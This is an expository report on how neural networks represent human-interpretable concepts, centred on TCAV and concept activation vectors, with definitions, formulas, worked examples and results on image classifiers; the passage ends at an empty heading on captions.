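# Concepts and features in neural networks as human-interpretable properties of the input

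## What "feature" and "concept" mean, and how a network could contain one

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple numerical steps. Training on examples sets the numbers that govern those steps, so nobody writes a rule about stripes into a network that sorts photographs of animals. Yet researchers often say that such a network "has a feature" for stripes, or "represents the concept" *striped*. They mean that something inside the network tracks a property of the photograph that a person can also recognise. Such claims matter to engineers who have to inspect a network before relying on it. In *Concept Embedding Analysis*, Schwalbe (2022) gives the example of a pedestrian detector whose output doesn't identify heads or legs, though an auditor may want to know whether anything inside the detector tracks them.

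### Inside a zebra classifier

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV using the example of a network that recognises zebras. TCAV tests how strongly a network's output responds to a concept that a person has defined by examples.

A photograph enters the network as a list of numbers. At 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, the list has 150,528 entries, called the input variables. Each layer of the network computes a new list of numbers from the previous one, usually by taking weighted sums and then applying a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative results with zero. The numbers that a layer computes for a given photograph are that layer's *activations*. The final layer produces one score per class, called a *logit*, which the program converts into a probability.

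You can cut the network at any layer. If $f(x)$ is the activations that photograph $x$ produces there, and $h$ is everything the network does afterwards to get the zebra logit, then the logit is $h(f(x))$. If the layer has 500 numbers, every photograph becomes a point in a 500-dimensional space, and a *direction* in that space is a way of changing all 500 numbers in fixed proportions. The dot product measures how far a point lies along a direction by multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results. A *linear classifier* compares that total with a threshold. *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (2021) uses such a classifier for a concept $c$, which is present in activations $v$ if $\langle v_c, v\rangle > t_c$, where $v_c$ is a direction and $t_c$ a threshold. The boundary between yes and no is flat, and $v_c$ is perpendicular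 to it.

The pixels of a photograph already contain its stripes, so there needs to be a reason to look for them in the activations. We can write the property as a function, where $P(x) = 1$ if photograph $x$ is striped and $0$ if it isn't, or some value in between if stripedness comes in degrees. For some kinds of data, a function like this is short. *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (2020) writes a concept as $c = g(x)$ and, following the way doctors define conditions in medical records, lets $g$ be a list of the entries that belong to the concept, which a user can read and check.

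No list of pixels defines *striped*. If a picture of regular black and white stripes is shifted sideways by the width of one stripe, every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black, but the picture is just as striped as before. The pixel-by-pixel average of the two pictures is plain grey. A linear classifier on pixels must give the grey picture the average of the two striped pictures' scores, so if it accepts both striped pictures, it also accepts the grey one, which has no stripes. No linear classifier on pixels can therefore compute the property, even for these regular stripes. Recognizing stripes in general also means handling diagonal stripes, stripes that bend around an animal's flank, and a zebra half in shade.

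One layer is enough to solve a small version of the problem. Suppose a picture has four pixels in a row, $x_1$ to $x_4$, each 1 for white or 0 for black, and let $s = x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4$. The layer has two units. One outputs $s$ when $s$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other outputs $-s$ when $s$ is negative and 0 otherwise.

| Picture | Pixels | $s$ | Activations | Dot product with (1, 1) |
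|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Stripes, shifted | (0, 1, 0, 1) | −2 | (0, 2) | 2 |
| Plain grey | (½, ½, ½, ½) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| White half, black half | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

A threshold of 1 along the direction (1, 1) now separates the striped pictures from the others. A network could contain a concept in this basic sense if its layers transform the input so that a property that was hard to pick out from the pixels lies along a direction. Training a real network is not guaranteed to produce such a clean separation for *striped*, which covers stripes of every width and orientation.

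The remaining tool is the *gradient*. The gradient of the zebra logit with respect to the activations lists how fast the logit changes as each activation rises a little. If the logit in the four-pixel example were $3a_1 + 3a_2$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two activations, the gradient would be (3, 3), and raising both activations by a small amount would raise the logit by six times that amount. Researchers can also take the gradient with respect to the pixels to get a *saliency map*, a picture that marks how much each pixel mattered to one prediction. A saliency map may highlight the zebra's flank, but the flank is striped, black and white, and horse-shaped, and the map doesn't show which of these properties mattered. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) similarly object in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that weights on pixels show which parts of one image mattered,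 while people tend to reason in terms of groups of similar examples.

### Three things called "feature"

In ordinary machine learning, a feature is an input variable, such as a column in a table or the brightness of a pixel. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) contrasts this older use with the one in interpretability research, where a feature is an abstraction inside the model, such as a curve detector. Researchers also use "feature" for the curve itself, which is in the picture rather than the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes the two with terms from philosophy. The *vehicle* is the neuron or direction that represents something, and the *content* is what it represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. In the zebra classifier, then, "feature" can mean the brightness of one pixel, the property of being striped, or the direction (1, 1).

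Recent definitions use different senses of the word. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) defines features as human-interpretable properties that activations encode, which is the content sense with the added requirement that people can understand the property. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, choose the vehicle sense. They define a feature as a subspace (a direction, or several taken together) and treat whether people can interpret it as a separate empirical question. They also note that other researchers apply the word to single neurons, to directions, to nodes in a circuit, and to the entries in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, combines the two senses. It defines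 a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that corresponds to a concept, and whose activation both predicts and causally affects the concept's presence or expression. This definition is demanding because researchers must show that a direction has a causal effect before they can call it a feature.

The disagreement comes partly from sloppiness and partly from a lack of theory. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) observe in *Alternating Gradient Flows* that mechanistic interpretability has no theoretical framework that formally defines features or predicts when they emerge.

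In this report, a *feature* is any property of the input that a network represents internally, whether or not people understand it. A *concept* is a property of inputs that a person can recognise and either name or show by examples. Pixels are called input variables, and neurons and directions are called by their own names. If features were human-interpretable by definition, a network could not have a feature that no human understands. With separate definitions, how far a network's features coincide with human concepts is an empirical question.

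### What counts as a concept

*Concept* also has many definitions. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) says that defining the term precisely "is not easy" and instead lists desirable properties. Examples of a concept should be meaningful on their own and mean roughly the same thing to different people. They should resemble each other and differ from examples of other concepts. The concept should also matter to the prediction it is supposed to explain.

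*Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) compares the definitions of "concept" used for images. The most common is a notion that natural language can describe, such as an entry in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Schwalbe also uses this definition and, drawing on earlier work, lists the kinds of concept found in images: scenes (*rainy*), whole objects, parts of objects, materials (*wooden*), colours, and textures (*striped*). The definition works poorly for things that people recognise but have no word for. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by using a set of example images to define a concept.

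Other researchers treat a concept as a meaningful region of an image. This definition suits *ear* and *beak*, but it suits *striped* less well, since stripedness is a quality of a region, and *rainy* hardly at all. In the older tradition of symbolic AI, a concept is a logical predicate whose meaning comes from its relations to other predicates: if there is a head, there should be a person, or at least some animal, that it belongs to. By this stricter standard, a network that sorted heads from non-heads without error would still have only part of the concept if it treated heads as free-standing objects. Lee and colleagues say that the field has hardly explored this approach, and they would like to see more work on it.

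Lee and colleagues quote a definition from the survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that requires concepts to be human-interpretable, high-level, and "important for the model's decision-making process". The last condition causes a problem when someone tests whether a zebra classifier relies on stripes and finds that it doesn't. Under this definition, *striped* is then not a concept for that classifier, so the natural way to report the result, "the concept turned out not to matter", makes no sense. Importance is a reasonable requirement for an explanation, which is how *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* treats it, but not for a concept. The glossary of the survey's later journal version, by Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), omits this condition and defines a concept as a high-level abstraction that people can understand and that captures key patterns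 in data, such as object parts, colours or textures.

Poeta and colleagues also sort concepts into four types: attributes that people define, clusters of similar samples that the network has learned, representative examples or parts of them (prototypes), and phrases from a text description of a class. The learned clusters differ from the other types because people may not have thought of them beforehand. *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) treats all concepts as learned, defining them as patterns that the model has learned and that people can link to visual attributes. Yeh and colleagues loosely define a concept as a vector that stands for the activations of the relevant inputs. Both definitions use "concept" for something in the network rather than something in the photograph, and "feature" shifts in the same way from what is represented to what represents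 it. *Machine concept* is a better name for the network's own grouping.

The most general definition that Poeta and colleagues give comes from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics. A formal concept is a set of objects paired with a set of attributes, such that the objects are exactly those that have all the attributes, and the attributes are exactly those that all the objects share. For example, if the objects are a zebra, a tiger and a horse, and the attributes are *striped* and *hoofed*, then the zebra and the tiger paired with *striped* are a formal concept. If we remove the tiger, the only striped animal left is the zebra, which also has hooves, so any formal concept that includes *striped* must also include *hoofed*. We need a striped animal without hooves in the data to separate *striped* from *hoofed*. The same problem can arise when someone defines a concept by collecting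 photographs of it.

### Having, representing and using a property

"The classifier recognises zebras by their stripes" combines three claims. The first is that the photographs *have* stripes, which is a fact about the photographs. The second is that the network *represents* stripes, which is a fact about how its activations vary from one photograph to another. The third is that the network *uses* stripes, meaning that its zebra logit depends on whatever represents them.

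Accuracy alone does not establish either of the last two. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes a car classifier that relies on the highway in the background. If cars and highways nearly always appear together in the data, the classifier scores well in training and on similar test images but fails on a car parked somewhere else. A zebra classifier could rely on dry grassland in the same way.

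A network can also represent a property without using it to compute its output. If we add a third unit to the four-pixel example, with an activation $g$ that responds to grass, and set the zebra logit to $5g$, the direction (1, 1, 0) still separates striped from unstriped pictures perfectly. But the gradient of the logit is (0, 0, 5), so neither moving along that direction nor deleting both stripe units would change the logit for any picture.

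"Represents" is the hardest of the three words to define. In the weakest sense that *Use and usability* (2026) distinguishes, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, much as a person's heart rate represents their excitement. This sense is too weak to be useful here, because even the pixels represent stripes by that standard. Each layer computes its activations only from the previous layer's output, so no layer can carry more information about stripes than the pixels do. But later layers can change how easy that information is to read off, so researchers require that a simple readout, typically a linear classifier, be able to extract it.

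*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets a much stricter standard, under which activations represent a property only if they correlate with it, the network uses that information for its task, and the activations can *mis*represent the property. For example, copying the relevant information from a striped picture into the activations for a plain horse should predictably make the network more likely to mistake the horse for something striped. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria of this kind, which Harding proposed in 2023, and objects that tying representation to a particular task makes the resulting claims less general, and that the definition need not include the possibility of error.

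Keeping use out of the definition lets researchers study separately whether a network represents a property and whether it uses that property. It also makes "represents" a weaker term. Joshi and colleagues argue for an even weaker description, that a successful readout shows only that the property is decodable from a layer. Their caution is reasonable, because if every striped animal in the examples stands on grass, a classifier that seems to detect stripes may be detecting grass. To learn whether the network uses the property, researchers have to change or remove the part that seems to represent it and see whether the output changes.

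### Three views and three disputed questions

Some researchers start with a concept that people have defined and measure how the network responds to it. Others hold that the network determines what its features are, so researchers have to find them first and name them afterwards. Still others add that some of what a network represents matches no concept that people have, and that people might learn it from the network.

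The views differ on whether a direction's name fits, since a direction labelled *striped* may respond to grass, or to any sharp contrast between black and white. They also differ on whether a concept is one stable direction or changes with the layer, the examples and the context, and on whether finding a concept in a network shows that the network uses it.

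## The view that people define the concept

People who have to judge a classifier ask questions in their own vocabulary. A doctor may want to know whether a cancer model's predictions depend on fused glands, which a list of important pixels doesn't show. Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, made this point in a Quanta Magazine interview, *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (2019). People describe a photograph by saying that there is a dog in it with really puffy hair, she said, not by reciting the colour values of pixels 100 to 200. Kim and colleagues therefore let the person asking the question define the concept and built a measurement around that definition.

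### What saliency maps leave out

Saliency maps were among the most popular ways to explain image classifiers when TCAV appeared. The basic kind shows the gradient of a class's logit with respect to the pixels, and each map describes one picture. Kim and colleagues imagine the maps for two photographs of cats, with the ears brighter in one than in the other, and ask how important ears are to the class "cat". Neither map shows this, so the user has to look through many maps and form an impression. The user also can't choose which concept to test. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a picture of someone at a cash machine, where people would rather ask whether the network used the machine or the person, which mattered more, and whether the same is true of other pictures in the class.

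There was also some doubt about whether the maps depend on the network at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer, Kim and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the maps at each stage. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed however much of the network was random. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank picture and the real one, still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values in its maps no longer correlated with the original. An edge detector, which involves no network, produced strikingly similar pictures.

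This result doesn't discredit all saliency maps, since the plain gradient and another method, GradCAM, passed the same tests. Later work also made the tests look less decisive. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network*, point out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. They also showed that maps of pure noise score very well, because noise never resembles the original map. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), plain and guided backpropagation both passed a redesigned version of the test, so it gave no reason to prefer one to the other.

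*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), also co-authored by Kim, later raised a stronger objection. It applies to methods whose attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for an input and its average output on some baseline, and which treat each variable separately when the model does. Integrated gradients and SHAP, another widely used method, meet both conditions. The paper proves that, for model classes as rich as neural networks, a user who relies on such attributions can't be sure of doing better than random guessing about how the model behaves near an input. For example, suppose a model with one input variable outputs $4x - x^2$, the baseline is 0 and the input is 3. The output is 0 at the baseline and 3 at the input, so the variable gets an attribution of +3. But the slope at 3 is −2, so raising the variable slightly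 lowers the output. The plain gradient gives the right answer for very small changes, and TCAV uses a gradient.

The complaints about single pictures and fixed questions are a better argument against using pixel maps than the randomisation tests and the theorem, which apply only to particular methods. The complaints apply to any pixel map, even a perfectly faithful one.

### Two vector spaces and four goals

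Kim and colleagues describe the problem as one of translation. The state of a network lies in a vector space $E_m$, whose basis vectors correspond to things like pixels and neural activations. People think in a different space, $E_h$, whose basis vectors correspond to an unknown set of human concepts. An interpretation is a function

$$g: E_m \to E_h,$$

and if $g$ is linear, they call the result a *linear interpretability*.

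The paper doesn't argue that human concepts really form a vector space, and it's unclear what half of *striped* plus twice *wooden* would mean. The method only needs to find one vector $v$ in the network's space for a given concept. The dot product of $v$ with the activations then serves as one coordinate in the human space, so someone interested in five concepts can compute five coordinates without knowing the rest of $E_h$. The paper accepts that $g$ will be incomplete, because it may fail to explain parts of the network's state and can't cover every concept people have.

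Four goals shaped the design:

- *Accessibility*: the user should need little or no expertise in machine learning.
- *Customization*: the method should work for any concept, including those that nobody considered during training.
- *Plug-in readiness*: it should work on a finished network without retraining or modifying it.
- *Global quantification*: it should describe a whole class of inputs with one number.

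Customization and global quantification respond directly to the complaints about saliency maps. Plug-in readiness separates TCAV from a rival approach that begins with much the same complaint. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, also observe that pixels are rarely the units in which people understand images, and they propose building the concepts into the network. In the simplest version, the output is

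$$f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\,h_i(x),$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the degree to which concept $i$ is present and $\theta_i(x)$ is its weight for this input. Training penalises weights that change abruptly between similar inputs. The explanation is then part of the calculation, so nobody has to reconstruct it afterwards.

The drawback is that such a network has to be trained from scratch. In the Quanta Magazine interview, Kim said that AI models were already in use everywhere, many of them at Google, and wished good luck to anyone who hoped to replace them with interpretable ones. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede that explanation after the fact may be the only option for existing networks. Their approach also doesn't guarantee that people define the concepts. Ideally an expert supplies them, but in their experiments the network learned its own, and people had to work out what each one was from typical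 examples.

### From examples to a direction

TCAV starts with two sets of pictures. One set, $P_C$, shows the concept $C$. For *striped*, it might contain striped shirts, wallpaper and fish. The other set, $N$, usually contains random pictures. The sets can be small. Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine for one of their tests. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) puts the average at about 50 per concept in Broden, a labelled collection that researchers often use for this purpose.

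The analyst then picks a layer $l$, runs every picture through the network up to that layer, and records the activations $f_l(x)$. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, a layer's activations form a block with a width, a height and a number of channels. TCAV flattens this block into a single list of numbers, so a layer with 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels gives a point in a space of 100,352 dimensions.

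Next, the analyst trains a linear classifier to tell the two piles of activations apart. As Yeh and colleagues write it, this means choosing a vector $v$ and a number $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_{j} L\big(y_j,\; v\cdot f_l(x_j) + b\big),$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for a picture of the concept and 0 for a random one, and $L$ is a penalty for getting the answer wrong. The result is a flat boundary with most of the concept's examples on one side. The vector $v$ is perpendicular to that boundary and points towards the concept's side. Scaled to length 1, it is the *concept activation vector*, or CAV, written $v_C^l$. Moving parallel to the boundary leaves the classifier's output unchanged, while moving along the CAV raises it as fast as possible, and for this reason the CAV stands for "more of the concept". The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.

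The penalty can vary. Wenkmann and Garreau report that the original software defaults to a linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest gap between the two sets of pictures, and that logistic regression is also common. Another method takes much less computation because it skips training and subtracts the average activations for the random pictures from the average for the concept's pictures.

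This procedure always produces a vector, even if the pictures have nothing in common. In the zebra classifier's 500-number layer, 60 pictures are 60 points in a space of 500 dimensions. A flat boundary can almost always split them into any two groups, such as thirty random photographs and thirty others, because there are far more numbers to adjust than points to separate. Success on the training pictures therefore means very little, so analysts test the boundary on pictures they held back. If it does badly there, *FastCAV* (2025) follows Kim and colleagues in concluding that the network has not sufficiently learned the concept at that layer.

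### From a direction to a score

A good CAV establishes only that the two piles are separable at that layer. To connect the concept to a class, TCAV asks how the class's logit would change if an input's activations moved slightly along the CAV. Let $h_{l,k}$ be the part of the network that turns the activations of layer $l$ into the logit of class $k$. The *conceptual sensitivity* of class $k$ to concept $C$, for input $x$, is

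$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)+\epsilon v_C^l\big)-h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C^l .$$

The fraction is the change in the logit divided by the size of the step. The right-hand side is the quick way to compute it, as the dot product of the CAV with the gradient of the logit with respect to the activations. A saliency map uses a similar gradient but gives one number per pixel, rather than one number per concept for the whole input.

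The last step covers the whole class. If $n_k$ inputs have the label $k$, and $n_k^{+}$ of them have a positive conceptual sensitivity, the *TCAV score* is

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{n_k^{+}}{n_k},$$

the share of the class's inputs for which a small step towards the concept would raise the logit. A score of 0.9 for *striped* and "zebra" means that this holds for nine zebra photographs out of ten.

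In the Quanta Magazine interview, Kim explains the score more loosely, as how much the probability of a prediction increases when the concept is added. The formula instead measures how often the effect is positive, regardless of its size. It also uses the logit of one class, and a class can lose probability while its logit rises. If a step towards *striped* adds 1 to the zebra logit and 3 to the tiger logit, the zebra's sensitivity is positive, but "zebra" becomes less probable relative to "tiger".

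### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$. Two pictures of the concept have activations (3, 1) and (3, 3), and two random pictures have (1, 1) and (1, 3). The boundary with the widest gap is the vertical line $a_1 = 2$, so the CAV is (1, 0). Subtracting the random pictures' average, (1, 2), from the concept pictures' average, (3, 2), gives (2, 0), which is also (1, 0) when scaled to length 1.

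Now let the logit of the class be the product $a_1 a_2$. Its gradient is $(a_2, a_1)$, and the dot product of that with (1, 0) is simply $a_2$. Four inputs from the class give these sensitivities:

| Activations | Gradient | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 1 | yes |
| (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 2 | yes |
| (3, −1) | (−1, 3) | −1 | no |
| (2, 3) | (3, 2) | 3 | yes |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The CAV is the same for every input, but the sensitivity varies because the later part of the network isn't linear. If the logit were a weighted sum of the activations, as it is when the chosen layer is the last one before the logits, every input would have the same gradient and therefore the same sensitivity. The score from a single CAV could then only be 0 or 1.

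If the third input were at (3, −100), its sensitivity would be −100 instead of −1. The average sensitivity would fall from 1.25 to −23.5, but the TCAV score would still be 0.75. Kim and colleagues note that the score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity and that one could use a measure that accounts for size. Counting signs has the advantage that the result always lies between 0 and 1, whatever the scale of the activations in a layer. However, a score of 0.75 can occur with a strong effect, a weak one, or an average effect in the opposite direction.

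Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, criticise the score for ignoring the size of sensitivities and for jumping at zero. A sensitivity of 0.001 counts as 1, while a sensitivity of −0.001 counts as 0. They replace each 1 or 0 with $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through ½ at zero, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply it rises. With $\alpha = 1$, the four inputs contribute about 0.84, 0.98, 0.16 and 1.00, for a score of 0.74. Changing −1 to −100 lowers the score only to 0.70, because an input can never contribute less than 0. The smooth version fixes the treatment of sensitivities near zero, where the sign may be an accident of the CAV's training, but very large effects still count for little more than moderate ones.

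The original formula counts only positive sensitivities, so it treats zero the same as a negative value. In the classifier whose zebra logit was $5g$, with $g$ responding only to grass, the direction for stripes was (1, 1, 0) and the gradient was (0, 0, 5), so every sensitivity is exactly 0. The TCAV score is therefore 0, the same as if stripes always lowered the logit. A trained CAV would usually have a small accidental entry in the grass position, and the score would then be 1 if that entry were positive and 0 if it were negative.

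### Testing the score against chance

To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues train many of them for the same concept, typically 500, each against a different batch of random pictures. Each run gives its own TCAV score. A two-sided t-test then compares the average of these scores with 0.5. It computes

$$t = \frac{\bar T - 0.5}{s_T/\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\bar T$ is the average score, $s_T$ the standard deviation of the scores and $n$ the number of runs, and asks how often chance alone would produce a value this far from zero in either direction. If that probability is small enough, they treat the concept as related to the class. Wenkmann and Garreau describe the usual arrangement, in which the analyst divides a large pool of random pictures into separate batches and reports the average score. They give the practical reason too: one run may produce a score of 0.7 and the next a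 score of 0.5.

Scores are compared with 0.5 because that is the average expected when the "concept" pictures are just another random batch of the same size. Swapping the two batches would reverse the CAV, so each direction is as likely as its opposite, and a given input's sensitivity is as likely to be positive as negative. In the grass classifier, the accidental entry would be positive in about half of the runs, so the scores of 0 and 1 would average about 0.5. The test would then correctly find no evidence of a relation, although any single run would have seemed to show a strong one.

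The paper also applies a Bonferroni correction, which tightens the threshold when someone tests several hypotheses. With $m$ hypotheses, each must reach $p < \alpha/m$. Kim and colleagues use $m = 2$, so the usual threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025. This is lenient for a broad search, because an analyst who tries 20 concepts at 10 layers runs 200 tests, and about five of them would pass even if none of the concepts mattered.

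With 500 runs, the test also detects very small departures from 0.5. If the scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2, then $t$ is about 3.4 and the probability is below 0.001. The concept passes easily, even though on average only 53% of the class's inputs have a positive sensitivity. Passing is evidence that the score isn't noise, but an analyst still has to look at the score itself to judge whether it's of interest.

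A less obvious gap in the test is that only the random batches change between runs, while the concept's pictures stay the same. If an analyst chooses 30 random photographs once, calls them a concept, and trains 500 CAVs with them, any accidental peculiarity in the photographs, perhaps a little more sky than usual, will be present in every run. The CAVs will tend to be skewed in the same direction, so the average score can differ reliably from 0.5 even though the photographs have no concept in common. Yeh and colleagues, like Mucsányi and colleagues, describe a version in which the analyst also computes TCAV scores for many random sets of pictures treated as concepts, and counts the real concept as related to the class only if its scores differ significantly from theirs. This version is better because it takes account of accidents in the concept's pictures as well as in the random batches.

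### Relative concept activation vectors

The comparison set can be another concept instead of random examples. CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often point in similar directions, because pictures of both show hair, heads and faces and so differ from random photographs in many of the same ways. Kim and colleagues use this overlap by training the classifier to separate one concept from the other. The result is a *relative CAV*, which *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) describes as pointing from the activations of one concept towards those of the other. Whatever the two sets of pictures share has little influence on this direction, because it appears on both sides of the boundary.

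With more than two concepts, each relative CAV contrasts one concept with the rest. For example, the relative CAV for *striped* might come from comparing striped pictures with a mixture of dotted and meshed ones.

A relative score compares one concept with another rather than with random pictures, so it can seem to disagree with the ordinary score. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that dotted pictures land at (3, 5) and (3, 7), and that the original concept, at (3, 1) and (3, 3), is *striped*. The boundary between the two is the horizontal line $a_2 = 4$, and the relative CAV from dotted to striped is (0, −1). The sensitivity along it is $-a_1$, which gives −2, −1, −3 and −2 for the four inputs in the table. The relative score for *striped* is therefore 0, although its ordinary score was 0.75. This means only that a small step from dots towards stripes lowers the logit for all four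 inputs, not that stripes count against the class. Compared with random pictures, both textures raise the logit for most inputs. The CAV for *dotted* with the widest gap points along (1, 1), and its score is 1. Yeh and colleagues accordingly recommend relative CAVs for finding out which of several concepts is most relevant, rather than whether a concept is relevant at all.

### What the view commits its holders to

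On this view, the examples define the concept. The word *striped* is a label for the user and isn't used in the calculation. A concept can therefore go unnamed, but it must have example pictures, which rules out some concepts. In a Quanta Magazine interview, Kim gives the example of love, which is hard to express in images, so a user can't readily test an image classifier for it. Relative CAVs show that the comparison set is also part of the definition. *Striped* as opposed to random photographs and *striped* as opposed to dotted are different directions with different scores, so a TCAV result is incomplete unless the analyst specifies the comparison. The formulas can't show whether a set of pictures captures what its collector had in mind.

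The view also assumes that a linear map is good enough. The classifier's boundary is flat, so the concept's examples have to lie mostly on one side of it. If a layer placed a concept's pictures at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and all others at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), no straight line would separate them. An analyst would conclude from the classifier's failure that the network hadn't learned the concept at that layer, even though multiplying the two activations identifies it perfectly. Kim and colleagues defend the assumption by citing earlier experiments in which simple linear classifiers found meaningful directions in trained networks. Those experiments are a good reason to expect the method to work often, but they don't show how often it misses a concept.

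The directional derivative also relies on linearity because, as Mucsányi and colleagues explain, it replaces the later part of the network with a linear approximation around each input. The approximation is reliable for tiny steps but may fail for larger ones. If the logit along a CAV followed the curve $4x - x^2$, an input at $x = 1$ would have a sensitivity of +2, yet moving it to $x = 5$ would lower the logit from 3 to −5. A positive sensitivity therefore doesn't establish that adding a lot of the concept would raise the class's logit.

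Finally, the concept doesn't have to be a training label, or anything the network's designers thought about. *FastCAV* says the advantage of defining concepts with a user's own images is that the definition doesn't depend on the training task or data. In the interview with Quanta Magazine, Kim imagines doctors who notice that a cancer model gives positive predictions for many images with a bluish tint. Nobody would have trained the model to recognise blue tints, but the doctors can collect examples and test for the tint, and a high score would reveal a fault in the model.

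However, the doctors have to notice the tint first. Yeh and colleagues point out that people may find several concepts mildly related to a prediction but miss the one that matters most, and TCAV scores don't show that it's missing. When the interviewer raised this, Kim said that work on discovering concepts automatically was under way, but that keeping people involved was the crux of interpretability. In her experience, medical experts don't want a machine to hand them a set of concepts. A doctor who treated diabetic eye disease was excited by TCAV because it let her test the many hypotheses she already had about what the model might be doing.

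## What tests with concept activation vectors have shown

A TCAV score is useful only if the CAV captures the concept its examples were chosen to represent and the score reflects what the network relies on. Kim and colleagues tested both conditions, mainly on image classifiers from 2015 and 2016 that are now of historical interest. Other researchers later applied the approach to a chess program and to large language models.

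### Sorting pictures

The easiest way to check a CAV is to rank new pictures by it and look at the highest-ranked ones. Kim and colleagues ranked pictures by the cosine similarity between their activations and the CAV, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They trained a CAV for "CEO" on pictures from ImageNet, a large labelled collection of photographs, and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three all showed pinstripes, perhaps because CEOs wear suits and ties. When they ranked pictures of neckties by a CAV for "model women", the top three all showed women in neckties.

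The rankings are good evidence that a CAV generalizes to pictures unlike the ones used to define it. They are weaker evidence that it captures the intended concept, because the CAV for "CEO" ranked pictures of pinstripes highly. That CAV seems to reflect whatever the CEO pictures had in common, including the clothes. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest using sorting to reveal biases in a set of examples.

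They also started from a random image and adjusted it to move its activations as far as possible along a CAV. The patterns produced with the CAVs for knitted texture, corgis and Siberian huskies looked to them like those concepts, but they judged this by eye and knew what each pattern was meant to show.

### GoogLeNet and Inception V3

Kim and colleagues then used relative CAVs to compute TCAV scores for two widely used photograph classifiers, at every layer of GoogLeNet and the last three layers of Inception V3.

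| Class | Concept with a high score | Reason to expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Fire engine | Red | Common sense |
| Zebra | Striped | Common sense |
| Dogsled | Siberian husky | Common sense |
| Dumbbell | Arms | Pictures generated from a network in 2015 showed dumbbells with an arm attached |
| Ping-pong ball | A particular race | An earlier study had noticed the association |
| Apron | Female | Suspicion of bias |

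A badly broken method would not have produced the results that match common sense, but a CAV that responds to something associated with the concept, such as contrast instead of stripes, could also have produced them. The dumbbell and ping-pong results are better evidence because researchers had already found the same associations by other means. The dumbbell result also needed only 30 pictures per concept. The gender and race scores are for categories that neither network was trained to recognise.

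The test against chance removed at least one misleading result. In one layer of GoogLeNet, *dotted* had a high score for zebras, but its CAVs failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, *striped* always ranked as the most important concept for zebras.

Kim and colleagues also estimated where in a network each concept first appears, using the accuracy of the CAVs' linear classifiers on held-out pictures. Accuracy for colours was high in every layer, while accuracy for objects and people rose towards the output. This agrees with earlier findings that lower layers detect simple things such as edges and that higher layers combine them. Kim and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds, since a linear classifier can miss a concept that a layer represents. The accuracies don't show whether the network's prediction of any class depends on the concept.

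In an appendix, Kim and colleagues tried TCAV on images altered to fool a network. The network labelled one image "zebra" with 100% confidence, though it looked like random noise, and gave the same label with 99% confidence to a slightly altered photograph of something else. For both images, the distribution of TCAV scores differed from that for real zebras. The scores therefore contained information that the final label didn't, but Kim and colleagues doubted that this was enough for a defence against such images.

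### An experiment with captions

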